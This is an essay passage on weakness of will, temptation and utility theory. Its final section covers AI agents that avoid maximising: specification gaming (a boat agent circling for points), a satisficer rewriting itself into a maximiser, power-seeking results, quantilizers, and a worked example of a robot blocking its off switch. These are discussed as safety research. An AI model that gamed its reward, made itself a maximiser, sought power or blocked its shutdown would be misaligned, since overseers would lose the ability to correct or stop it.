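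Mele told students about Joe, who judges it best to quit smoking on New Year's Eve but never decides to quit. Although Joe has broken no resolution, 80 per cent agreed that he "displays some weakness of will". Mele concluded that people count violating either a resolution or a judgement about what is best as weakness of will. But when he asked other students whether they agreed that Joe displays *no* weakness of will, only 58 per cent disagreed. May and Holton add that Joe talks of having to "psych himself up" to decide, so readers may think that he resolved to make a decision and then failed to.

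In their first experiment, May and Holton gave each of 97 people one of four stories. Newman eats doughnuts against his judgement and his diet plan. Christabel goes ahead with a planned affair that she thinks is a mistake. Rocky plans to play football against his better judgement, then loses his nerve and stays away. Kima has an affair that she planned and thinks is best. In a second experiment, they gave 274 students more uniform stories about a man deciding whether to skydive. Participants rated how much they agreed that the character displayed weakness of will, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

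| What the character violates | Average rating, four characters | Average rating, skydiver |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgement only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Each violation raised the ratings, which counts against Holton's original claim. But people were close to neutral about Christabel and Rocky, whereas on Mele's view either violation should have been enough for weakness of will. May and Holton conclude that weakness of will is a cluster concept. It has several typical features, and people apply it less readily the more of these are missing.

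The skydiver's low ratings are a difficulty, since the average was only neutral even when he violated both his judgement and his resolution. May and Holton suspected that people see less weakness in a harmless act. In a third experiment, 117 students read about Phil, who resolves to stay in and read but goes out with friends. The students saw somewhat more weakness of will when the friends were going to get drunk and pick fights with immigrants than when they were going to have pizza and watch a film. The effect was only just statistically significant, but Doucet and Turri (2014), in *Non-psychological weakness of will*, also found that people are more likely to call an action weak-willed if it has bad consequences.

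These studies can't show whether tempted people usually keep their judgement or revise it, because the stories stipulate what each character thinks. Readers are told that Newman went against what he thought best, so their answers show how they label such a person, not how many real dieters keep their judgement as he did. Since the harm an act does affects the label, people may also be partly expressing disapproval when they use it.

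### When it is rational to keep a resolution

Suppose the teacher resolved on Sunday to grade papers on Wednesday evening, but on Wednesday it seems to her that they can wait. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that if she usually forms sensible intentions, and usually reconsiders them because she is tempted, she should not reconsider unless she has strong evidence that this time is different. Suppose that nine times out of ten the papers can't wait, and breaking the resolution leaves her 3 units worse off. One time in ten they can, and the free evening leaves her 5 units better off. If she breaks the resolution whenever the thought occurs to her, she will be 2.2 units worse off on average (0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.2).

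On this defence, Sunday's resolution matters only as evidence about what is best on Wednesday. The teacher needn't owe anything to her past self, and the defence doesn't depend on whether rationality makes demands that link a person's attitudes at different times, which philosophers dispute. It also explains why a postponed deadline is a good reason to reconsider and tiredness is not. The postponement is new information, whereas she already expected to be tired when she made the resolution.

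Ainslie's work suggests another reason to keep a resolution, based on what a present-biased agent prefers at the moment of temptation. He thinks people treat today's choice as a sign of what they will do in future. Suppose the agent who is about to take the 6 will face the same choice next week, and expects to do then whatever she does now. Giving in both times is worth 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 9.6 to her now, and waiting both times is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.6 × 9 = 10.8. She should wait, even though she would take the 6 if she considered today's choice alone. But this reason holds only while she believes that today's choice predicts next week's. If she can persuade herself that today is an exception, she will again prefer the 6.

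In both cases, the agent who thinks it through judges that keeping the resolution is best after all. A teacher is harder to defend if she reopens the question, takes her own record into account, still concludes that television is best, and grades anyway. She then keeps her resolution by acting against her better judgement, which Yao calls strong-willed akrasia. Arpaly could defend her as she defended Emily, since grading may fit the teacher's reasons better if temptation has distorted her new judgement.

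Keeping a resolution can also be foolish. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and after one day is desperately thirsty. Holton thinks continuing would be stubborn, and that we would be reluctant to call drinking weak. Alison McIntyre thinks drinking does involve a failure, because the person's attempt to manage himself hasn't worked, but that carrying on no matter what would be much less rational. Yao regards strength of will as a virtue like diligence or efficiency, which people can exercise in a bad cause as well as a good one. On that view, someone who completes the fast may be both strong-willed and foolish, which seems more natural than denying that he has any strength of will.

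When someone breaks a good resolution, McIntyre thinks it is usually better that she still believes she should have kept it. If akrasia were always irrational and changing one's mind were not, a tempted person could avoid being called irrational by persuading herself that she was right to give in. McIntyre does not see this as much of an improvement, and calls it a modest accomplishment to stay clear-headed about one's reasons while failing to act on them. A teacher who still thinks on Wednesday night that she should have graded her papers also has a reason to arrange Thursday differently, perhaps by taking them to a library. Research reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such arrangements may work better than trying to resist temptation when it comes.

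## How far a richer utility function can represent these choices

A teacher who takes her papers to the library pays the bus fare and gives up an evening at home to remove the option of watching television. A standard maximiser would never pay to lose an option she could decline. Defenders of utility maximisation answer that the standard model leaves something out of the teacher's utility function. Adding the cost of each viewing explained why a maximising renter stops looking at flats, and adding temptation might explain why the teacher pays the bus fare.

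### Temptation as a term in the utility function

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, turned this answer into a theory. Their agent chooses twice. In the morning she chooses a menu, the set of dishes she will pick from at lunchtime, and at lunch she picks a dish. Each dish x has two utilities: u(x) is its value to her when it is the only dish on the menu, and v(x) is how tempting it is. At lunch she picks the dish with the highest u + v. In the morning, a menu A is worth

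U(A) = (highest u + v on A) − (highest v on A).

Suppose a salad has a u of 5 and a v of 0, and a burger has a u of 2 and a v of 4. With both on the menu, the burger totals 6 and the salad 5, so she eats the burger. That menu is worth 6 − 4 = 2 to her, and a menu with only the salad is worth 5. In the morning she would give up to 3 units of utility to have someone take the burger off the menu.

If the burger's v is lowered to 2, its total is 4, so she eats the salad, but the full menu is still worth only 5 − 2 = 3. The 2 units lost are the cost of self-control, which Gul and Pesendorfer define as the difference in v between the most tempting dish and the one she eats. She would give up as much as 2 units to have the burger taken off the menu, even though she isn't going to eat it. Someone who watched her only at lunch would conclude that she prefers salad, but couldn't tell that the burger's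 presence made her worse off.

She switches from the salad to the burger when the burger's v exceeds 3, the difference between the two meals in u. Until then she resists, which makes her worse off as the temptation grows. Once she gives in, further increases in the burger's v do her no more harm.

Gul and Pesendorfer derived the formula from preferences between menus, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility from preferences between lotteries. Three of their four axioms extend the standard ones. Under the fourth, Set Betweenness, if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the menu combining them is no better than A and no worse than B. A standard maximiser would find the combined menu as good as A, because A's best dish is still the best available. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the formula, for some u and v, ranks menus as she does.

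### What the formula rules out

In this model, only the most tempting dish on a menu determines how much effort it takes to resist temptation. If a burger and a pie are equally tempting, a woman who is resisting the burger can resist the pie as well with no extra effort. The model doesn't fit someone who can resist one dessert but not a whole trolley of them, or someone who wants both soup and salad on the menu because she can't tell which she will feel like. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation might build up as the menu grows, or vary at random, but they exclude both possibilities to stay close to the standard model.

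The formula also makes numerical predictions. Suppose we measure how much the woman values some menus, using gambles as Ramsey did:

| Menu | Value |
|---|---|
| salad | 5 |
| burger | 2 |
| pizza | 4 |
| salad and burger | 3 |
| salad and pizza | 4.5 |

The burger must then be 2 units more tempting than the salad, and the pizza half a unit more tempting than the salad. These values imply that she will choose pizza over a burger, that a menu of those two is worth 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, and that adding pizza to the menu of salad and burger will leave its value at 3. Any of these predictions could be false. Because u and v share a unit, a theorist can't explain away a failed prediction by rescaling temptation alone.

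### Whether she acts against her judgement

When the burger's v is 4, the woman eats it even though its u is lower than the salad's. What looks like akrasia is her best choice from the full menu, because Gul and Pesendorfer count the effort of resisting as a real loss to her. The salad would give her 5 − 4 = 1, and the burger gives her 2, though she wishes the burger weren't there. She has decided that resisting isn't worth the effort, and Watson thought no one could decide this while still judging, overall, that they should resist. Her case differs from that of Sam, who thought it best to abstain and drank anyway.

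We could instead read u as her judgement and u + v as the strength of her desire, which would bring the model close to Mele's account. She would then judge the salad best and eat the burger because she wants it more. This reading allows for akrasia, but she no longer maximises what she judges good when she chooses her lunch. Both readings predict the same choices of menu and lunch, so to decide between them we would have to ask her, while she is eating, which dish she judges best.

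Gul and Pesendorfer also consider an agent who cannot resist temptation. She always eats the most tempting dish, and in the morning she values a menu by the u of the dish she knows she will eat. She behaves as she would in older models, where her preferences change between morning and lunch. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) extend the comparison to present bias. They say that in finite settings their approach covers all the behaviour the older one generates and also allows for self-control.

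The two approaches differ on whether removing the burger is good for her. If her preferences change, removing it helps her morning self but leaves her lunchtime self worse off. If they stay the same, as Gul and Pesendorfer assume, she is simply better off. This conclusion seems right for most people who avoid burgers, but where the two models predict identical behaviour, it rests on the assumption that one ranking measures her good at both times rather than on anything she does.

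### Planner and doer

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) models a person as an organisation with a planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls spending in his own period and cares only about that period. Left to himself, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend it at once.

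The planner has two ways to restrain the doer. She can impose a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, which limits what he can do. Or she can make him feel guilty, so that each extra dollar he spends gives him less pleasure and he stops sooner. Guilt leaves him some discretion, but it also reduces his enjoyment of what he does spend.

Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to the owner of a bank who has always interviewed loan applicants as well as checking their credit scores. He hires a loan officer who judges applicants just as well but doesn't keep the profits and may be careless or dishonest. The owner may now do better to drop the interviews and rely on the score. If people are like organisations, they should also accept rules that look wasteful. Shefrin and Thaler give examples of choices that a single maximiser has no reason to make. For many years, savers joined Christmas clubs that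 paid no interest. Many students turn down subsidised loans at 3 per cent, although they could put the money in a savings account and make a certain profit.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) discussed the planner-doer model among Thaler's contributions when he won the Nobel prize in economics. The Academy wrote that self-control problems stop agents from carrying out their best plans even when they can work out what those plans are.

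### One agent or two

Gul and Pesendorfer's agent has a single, complete ranking of menus, so formally she is one maximiser. But Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, show that a planner and a doer in conflict can produce the same ranking. In their model, the planner wants the dish with the highest u + v, the doer wants the one with the highest v, and each puts in effort to win. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

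Take the burger with a v of 2. The doer gains 2 units if she eats the burger, and the planner gains 5 − 4 = 1 if she eats the salad. In equilibrium their efforts are in proportion to these stakes, so the doer wins two times in three. Looking ahead in the morning and valuing dishes by u, she expects

⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × 2 = 3,

which is what the full menu was worth to Gul and Pesendorfer's agent. Bénabou and Pycia add that a strong cue, such as the smell of frying, can raise the doer's odds. If it doubles them to four to one, the menu is worth only 2.6.

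We therefore can't tell from her choice of menu whether she is one agent who finds it hard to resist or two agents in conflict over lunch, but we might be able to tell from what she eats. The single agent eats salad every day, while the divided one eats a burger on two days out of three. This test works only if the days are otherwise alike, because a single agent who was hungrier on some days would also give in sometimes.

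I think the divided version no longer describes one maximising agent. The planner and the doer each maximise something, but the person's lunch results from their contest and doesn't maximise any utility function of her own. Bénabou and Pycia point out that even Gul and Pesendorfer need two rankings at lunchtime, one for what she chooses and one for what tempts her, so some of the conflict remains in their model.

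Neither model establishes which ranking should guide the choice. Shefrin and Thaler describe a man who prefers fish when he shops at three in the afternoon but meat at dinner time. He can't work out what to buy just from knowing that his preference will change. Buying fish is rational only if we assume that his earlier preference is in some sense the right one.

The same difficulty affects u, which represents what someone would commit herself to. Suppose a man crosses the street to avoid a charity collector because he knows he would give if she asked. Let keeping his money have a u of 5 and a v of 0, and giving a u of 2 and a v of 4. These are the same values as for the salad and the burger, so giving counts as a temptation in the model. But when she asks, he may think that giving is right and that crossing the street would have been shabby, and the formula can't distinguish that moral judgement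 from a craving.

### A utility function that fits any behaviour

If a theorist may add anything at all to the utility function, the defence always succeeds. Take an agent with a fixed pattern of behaviour, who does some definite thing in each situation. Call a complete record of events and of the agent's actions a history, and let

u(history) = 1 if the agent follows the pattern throughout, and 0 otherwise.

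Following the pattern has an expected utility of 1, whatever the odds of events outside the agent's control, and no option can have more, so the agent maximises expected utility. The same construction works for the teacher on her sofa, the professor who paid $60 to get his own contract back, the graduate with incomplete preferences, and people who make Allais's choices, which no utility function over money can fit. It also works for a rock, which maximises the function that assigns 1 to histories in which it lies still.

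Each such function predicts the behaviour that the theorist built into it, but the claim that *some* function fits the teacher predicts nothing, because another function would fit if she graded tomorrow instead of watching television. That claim doesn't explain her behaviour either, since the only way to write the function down is to list what she does. The function's values also don't depend on what she judges good, since it assigns 1 to watching television even while she tells a friend that she should be grading.

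The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't prevent this, because it takes the list of outcomes as given. To make a claim that could be false, a theorist has to say in advance what utility may depend on. The professor is not maximising if utility depends only on which contract he holds and how much money he has, and the woman will never pay to remove a burger from the menu if it depends only on what she eats. Gul and Pesendorfer loosen that restriction slightly by letting the menu matter as well as the dish, but only through its most tempting item.

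A theorist can also require one function to fit choices from many menus. As Giarlotta and Petralia explain, economists call choices rationalisable if a single ranking picks out what the agent takes from every menu. Some ranking will always fit a choice from one menu, but there may be none that fits choices from two.

### The last apple

Amartya Sen gave an example of reasonable choices that no utility function over the options alone can represent. A diner would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket, so she politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Her first choice requires u(nothing) > u(apple), and her second requires u(apple) > u(nothing). Economists call this menu dependence, because her ranking of two options changes with what else is available.

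Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can't represent her either. Their agent chooses the option with the highest u + v from every menu. They show that this depends on their independence axiom, and that without it an agent could choose x from one menu and y from another, even if both menus offer x and y.

Another of Sen's examples is easier to reconcile with utility maximisation. You would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but if he offered you a choice of tea or cocaine, you might well go home. You learn something about him from the extra option, which changes what you expect from having tea there. The diner, by contrast, learns nothing she needs to know about the first apple from the presence of a second.

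A utility function can represent her choices if we describe her options more finely. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, so the function can assign 0 to taking the last apple, 1 to taking nothing and 2 to taking an apple when another remains. But the professor could likewise say that choosing contract A when C was available is different from choosing A when B was available. If every difference between menus can count as a difference between options, a utility function can again fit any set of choices.

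John Broome proposed that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Good manners are a reason to care whether an apple is the last one, and the professor would need a reason of his own. I think this is the right kind of limit, but it means the theorist must decide what it is reasonable to care about before asking whether the agent is maximising.

The appeal to manners can also pass a test of its predictions about other choices, which the professor's excuse would probably fail. If the diner is being polite, she should leave the last biscuit too, take the last apple when she is eating alone, and happily accept it if her host puts it on her plate. Merely relabelling her options to fit two choices would give no reason to expect any of this.

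### When choice and welfare come apart

The diner would have enjoyed the last apple. In the repaired function, taking nothing scores higher than taking the apple because she thinks it right to leave it, not because going without is better for her. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) argued that economists overlook such cases because they assume that people choose what serves their own welfare.

Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy when another person's suffering makes you miserable, so helping them improves your own welfare as well as theirs. A utility function can easily include this. You act from commitment when you help because you think the suffering is wrong, even if you expect that doing something else would leave you better off.

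Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when the second takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," says the first, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. Sen answers that the first boy would have lost nothing if he would have taken the small apple out of sympathy. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, while wanting the large one.

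A defender of maximisation can say that the boy's utility function should include the enjoyment he would have got from behaving well, and sometimes it should. But if the only evidence for that enjoyment is that he would have taken the small apple, the defender has defined the boy's welfare as whatever he chooses, which Sen called definitional egoism.

*Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces a passage in which Sen complains that economists expect one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise what he thinks should be done and describe what he does. Sen says that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". We need them to describe the teacher's ordinary evening, when she chooses television, thinks she should be grading, and might be better off going to bed early than doing either. Sen suggested that people can also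 rank their own preference orderings, as someone does when she wishes she liked vegetarian food more.

The repairs differ in which of these jobs their utilities can do.

| Repair | What it represents | What it predicts | Does its utility measure what the agent judges good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation utility | Paying to remove an option, and resisting one at a cost | The values of new menus and the choices from them | u does if she would commit herself to what she judges best; u + v does only if she also counts the effort of resisting as a reason to give in |
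| Planner and doer | Conflict between long-run plans and present desires | Self-imposed rules like those in firms and, in Bénabou and Pycia's version, how often she gives in | The planner's may; the doer's doesn't |
| Finer descriptions of options | Manners, and other reasons that depend on the menu | Similar behaviour wherever the same reason applies | Often, though what she judges good may be bad for her |
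| 1 for the actual behaviour, 0 for the rest | Any fixed behaviour | Nothing beyond the behaviour built into it | No |

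## Designing AI agents that do not maximise

Any fixed behaviour maximises some utility function, so whether an AI agent maximises depends on which function we mean. Engineers who want an agent that doesn't maximise usually mean that it shouldn't maximise the score they wrote as a stand-in for what they want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, collects cases in which optimising such a score led to unintended behaviour. An agent learning the boat-racing game CoastRunners earned points by circling endlessly to hit the same boost, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved to move fast grew large legs and fell over.

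Carey describes this problem, known as specification gaming, with a simple sum. For any action a,

performance(a) = explicit reward(a) + implicit reward(a).

The explicit reward is the score the agent receives, and the implicit reward covers everything else the designers care about, such as finishing the race. Among ordinary ways of steering a boat, a higher score usually goes with a better race, so the designers may not notice the omission. A maximiser searches far beyond these, and the highest-scoring action may have a terrible implicit reward.

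### Stopping at a threshold

An obvious remedy, based on Simon's aspiration level, is to let the agent stop when its score is high enough. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong examined this in a post called *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and its target is an expected utility of 9, so it can stop if it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips.

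An agent that maximises a capped utility, which rises with each paperclip up to nine and then stays flat, would not stop after making nine. However many times it has counted them, it may have miscounted, so it can always raise its expected utility slightly by counting again.

Armstrong's agent avoids the endless counting, but it will accept strange gambles. One commenter pointed out that a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, which is above the level the agent requires, though the agent would almost certainly end up with nothing. The capped maximiser would give this gamble almost no value.

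Armstrong's main worry was that a satisficer able to rewrite its own code might turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position, unless others punish it for being a maximiser. So if a satisficer has a complicated plan for reaching its target level of expected utility, and can easily rewrite itself, it can reach that level by becoming a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self.

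Several commenters objected that a satisficer which already expects to reach its level has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would itself meet the requirement, whereas staying a satisficer might not. Another commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer whose level is 9, on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected utility is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her level. She can reach it only by rewriting herself as a maximiser, because she would then hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

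Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole plan before the toss and stick to it. She would then plan to refuse the 9, as a maximiser would, but only because no other plan reaches her level. If her level were 8.5, she could accept the 9 and remain a satisficer.

Armstrong later decided that the satisficer's undefined behaviour was the more serious problem. Suppose an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5, and pressing a button will make one paperclip, which is enough. It could just press the button, or it could first turn itself into a maximiser of something else or send out a machine to convert the universe into cream cheese. All of these options meet the requirement. The rule does not require a satisficer to do the minimum, so designers who want minimal impact have to define that separately.

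This objection doesn't apply in quite the same way to Simon's satisficer, who takes the first satisfactory option he finds, but his behaviour depends on the order in which he searches. A house seller receives ordinary offers in an order set by the market, whereas the designers of a very capable AI may not know which plans it will consider first.

### Whether non-maximisers keep their options open

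A designer can have the agent choose at random among the satisfactory outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies this rule along with many others. In its simplest example, Pac-Man can go left and be killed at once by a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six ways to assign them.

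| Death, cherry, apple | Maximiser | Satisficer with a level of 3 | Minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | dies | survives half the time | survives |
| 10, 0, 5 | dies | survives half the time | survives |
| 5, 10, 0 | survives | survives half the time | survives |
| 5, 0, 10 | survives | survives half the time | survives |
| 0, 10, 5 | survives | always survives | dies |
| 0, 5, 10 | survives | always survives | dies |

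The maximiser survives under four of the six assignments, and so does an agent that tries to get as little utility as possible. The satisficer is more likely to survive than die under two assignments, and is never more likely to die. Averaged over all six, it survives two-thirds of the time.

Turner and Tadepalli explain this by retargetability. An agent is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Pac-Man can get either of two fruits if he survives, while death is a single outcome. If a utility function makes a maximising Pac-Man choose death, swapping death's utility with that of either fruit makes him survive instead. A Pac-Man programmed always to run into the ghost is not retargetable, so the argument doesn't apply to him.

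Their general result concerns two sets of outcomes, where the larger contains n copies of the smaller. If we take any utility function and count its rearrangements, at least n times as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They prove this for maximisers, minimisers, random satisficers and any other agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options. An agent that is still running can usually bring about far more outcomes than one that is switched off, so they conclude that agents of these kinds tend to stay on and keep their options open, which they call seeking power.

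Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to learning, using the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most ways of rewarding the final screen favour leaving. But DQN, an early learning algorithm, never found its way out, and changing its rewards made no difference. They speculate that better algorithms are more retargetable because they can find more of the available outcomes.

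The result shows that lowering an agent's standards does not by itself remove this tendency. We can infer much less from it about any particular agent, because "most" means most rearrangements of a utility function, and designers don't choose utility functions by rearranging them at random. Even a Pac-Man who ignores utility and picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two-thirds of the time, and it would be odd to say he is seeking anything. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge they have not proved that people will build AI that seeks power over the world. They say the result is no cause for concern if the AI is aligned with human interests, and doesn't apply if its decisions can't be retargeted.

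### Drawing from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that doesn't depend on expected utility alone. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market, and which would cause a crash if that paid best. Her alternative is a quantilizer, which works as follows:

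1. Start with a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability. For trading, γ(a) might be the chance that a human trader would take action a.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution. If q is 0.01, these are the best-ranked actions that together make up 1 per cent of what human traders do.
4. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

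Keeping a fraction q of the distribution and scaling it back up to 1 multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q. The other actions drop to zero. (An action on the border may keep only part of its probability.) So if Q(a) is the chance that the quantilizer takes action a,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now suppose that each action has some cost c(a) that the designers left out of the utility function, and that this cost is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

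expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ.

The designers don't need to know what the cost is. Suppose a human trader has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a plan that crashes the market, and a crash costs other people $1 billion, so the expected cost is $1,000. A maximiser that ranks the plan first chooses it every time, while a quantilizer with q at 0.01 chooses it at most one time in ten thousand, at an expected cost of up to $100,000.

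Taylor also showed that no other rule with this protection gets more expected utility. To keep the cost within 1/q times the human's for every possible cost function, a rule must keep the probability of each action no higher than γ(a)/q, since the hidden cost might fall on that action alone. Within those limits, a rule gets the most expected utility by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as allowed, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what the quantilizer does.

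An easily run variant of the quantilizer draws 100 actions from γ and takes the one with the highest utility. An action with a probability of one in a million under γ has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being among the 100, so its chance of being chosen has the same upper limit as under a quantilizer with q at 0.01.

MIRI adds that a quantilizer may avoid Armstrong's problem of self-transformation. Building a maximiser is a good way to reach a threshold, but if the base distribution γ gives that action a very low probability, the quantilizer will rarely take it. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't cover the quantilizers that Taylor had in mind, because their proof assumes a base distribution that makes every outcome equally likely, whereas hers would make seizing resources rare.

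### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If human traders do serious hidden damage in 2 per cent of cases, a quantilizer with q set to 0.01 could do such damage every time without exceeding the bound.

Hard tasks make this worse. Suppose only one plan in ten thousand that a human scientist might propose would cure a certain disease, and one in a million would "cure" it by catastrophic means. To have a good chance of a cure, the designers must set q at about 0.0001. The agent may then have a 1 per cent chance of choosing a catastrophic plan. Leaving q at 0.01 and rerunning the agent until it proposes a plan that works would not avoid this risk, because about one in a hundred working plans could be catastrophic.

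MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a human trader sells heavily on one day in ten, for unrelated reasons, and that six such days in a row would crash the market. The chance that she sells heavily on six given days in a row is one in a million. If heavy selling ranks in the top tenth of actions each day, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 sells heavily every day. It stays within the bound each day, but the factor of 10 applies six times, so the bound on the probability of the whole sequence is 10⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 1, which is no limit. An agent could avoid this by drawing a single six-day plan from the distribution of human plans, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of days.

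The derivation also assumed that the hidden cost is never negative. Suppose that one human action in ten does 10 units of unnoticed harm, another one in ten does 10 units of unnoticed good, and the rest do neither, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful actions happen to rank highest, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 chooses only those. Its average harm is then 10, which exceeds the bound of ten times the human average of zero. Carey proves a weaker guarantee for cases where the hidden benefits have a known upper limit. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms have a limit, only copying the humans has a guarantee. If the harm has a limit but the benefits don't, either copying the humans or maximising the explicit reward gives the best guarantee, and a quantilizer does worse.

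Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, the designer wanted the car to reach the finish quickly but rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to move forward without falling but scored it on how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the agent got the normal game score, but the designer didn't want it to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring fraction of human games, out of 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

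In all three games, agents that maximised the score did so by gaming it, and performed badly by the designer's standard. The quantilizers did better. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation of all the human games, but those with larger values of q did not. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although Carey states in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. Of the three games, the theory provides a guarantee only for Video Pinball. The quantilizers may have fallen short partly because they learned to copy human play imperfectly from a sample, whereas the theory assumes an exact base distribution.

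### Passing a target from step to step

A quantilizer still favours options with higher utility, within limits, whereas an aspiration-based agent has a target with an upper end as well as a lower one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent of this kind. Its designers choose several quantities to measure and specify which combinations of expected totals are acceptable. The agent never combines these quantities into a single score. One of the paper's examples is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each.

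A target for a whole task doesn't specify what the agent should do next. Dima and colleagues solve this problem by working backwards to find the range of totals still possible after each action, then giving each step a target within that range.

Suppose a packing robot should pack an expected total of 10 boxes in two hours. In the first hour, it can use a slow line, which packs exactly 4, or a fast line, which is equally likely to pack 8 or jam after 2. In the second hour, it can pack 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8.

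- With the slow line, the expected total can be anything from 4 to 12. With the fast line, which packs 5 on average in the first hour, it can be anything from 5 to 13. Both ranges include 10, so the robot may use either. Suppose it uses the fast line.
- The target of 10 is five-eighths of the way from 5 to 13. The robot keeps that proportion for the second hour, where five-eighths of the way from 0 to 8 is 5. So its new target is 5 more boxes, whether or not the line jammed.
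- No single speed packs 5 boxes, so the robot chooses between two. It can pack 4 or 6 with equal probability, or 2 or 8 with equal probability.

The robot's expected total is 8 + 5 = 13 boxes if the line ran well and 2 + 5 = 7 if it jammed. These average 10, as the designers asked. When the target is a range instead of a single number, the robot moves the whole range in the same way, and shrinks it if part would be out of reach.

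Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total always meets the target if the target is feasible, the agent's model of the world is correct, and the task has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. The calculations remain manageable in large environments. But the guarantee covers only averages. If the robot chooses between 4 and 6 boxes in the second hour, it never packs exactly 10 in total, and an agent told to keep a room at an expected 20 degrees could toss a coin to decide whether to cool it to 0 or heat it to 40. Designers who care about this variation also have to measure it, or use the agent's remaining freedom of choice to reduce it.

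That freedom is the design's main attraction. A maximiser usually has only one best action, or a few equally good ones, whereas the robot could choose either line in the first hour and several pairs of speeds in the second. Its designers can therefore add safety criteria without giving up the target. For instance, they might prefer the pair 4 and 6 because the machine would never run at full speed.

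Good criteria are hard to find. One that looks only one step ahead can lead to the extreme actions it was meant to prevent. Suppose a robot has to pack 14 boxes in five hours, can pack up to 6 an hour, and follows the rule "each hour, do as little as you can while keeping the target within reach". It would pack 0, 0, 2, 6 and 6 boxes, working at its maximum rate for the last two hours. The guarantee also doesn't stop an agent from meeting a modest target by drastic means, so these criteria have to provide much of the safety.

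### Leaving the off switch alone

Elliott Thornley's proposal addresses the danger that an agent will prevent people from shutting it down. He wants designers to leave gaps in the agent's preferences deliberately, which is why he cared whether money pumps would force a capable agent to complete them. His agent has preferences between runs of the same length. For example, it prefers packing 8 boxes in two hours to packing 7 in the same time. It has no preference between any two runs of different lengths, however much better one looks.

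Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will switch the robot off after one hour. If it leaves the switch alone, it packs 4 boxes in a one-hour run and 8 in a two-hour run. It can reduce that chance to 1 per cent by blocking the switch, but this takes time, so it packs one box fewer in a run of either length.

| | Switched off after one hour | Runs for two hours | Expected boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
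| Leaves the switch alone | 4 | 8 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 |
| Blocks the switch | 3 | 7 | 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 7 = 6.96 |

A robot that maximises expected boxes blocks the switch. Thornley's robot compares the options separately for each length of run, and rejects an option if another does at least as well for every length and better for some. Leaving the switch alone is better for both lengths, so the robot does that. Blocking the switch would make a long run more likely, but the robot doesn't prefer long runs to short ones.

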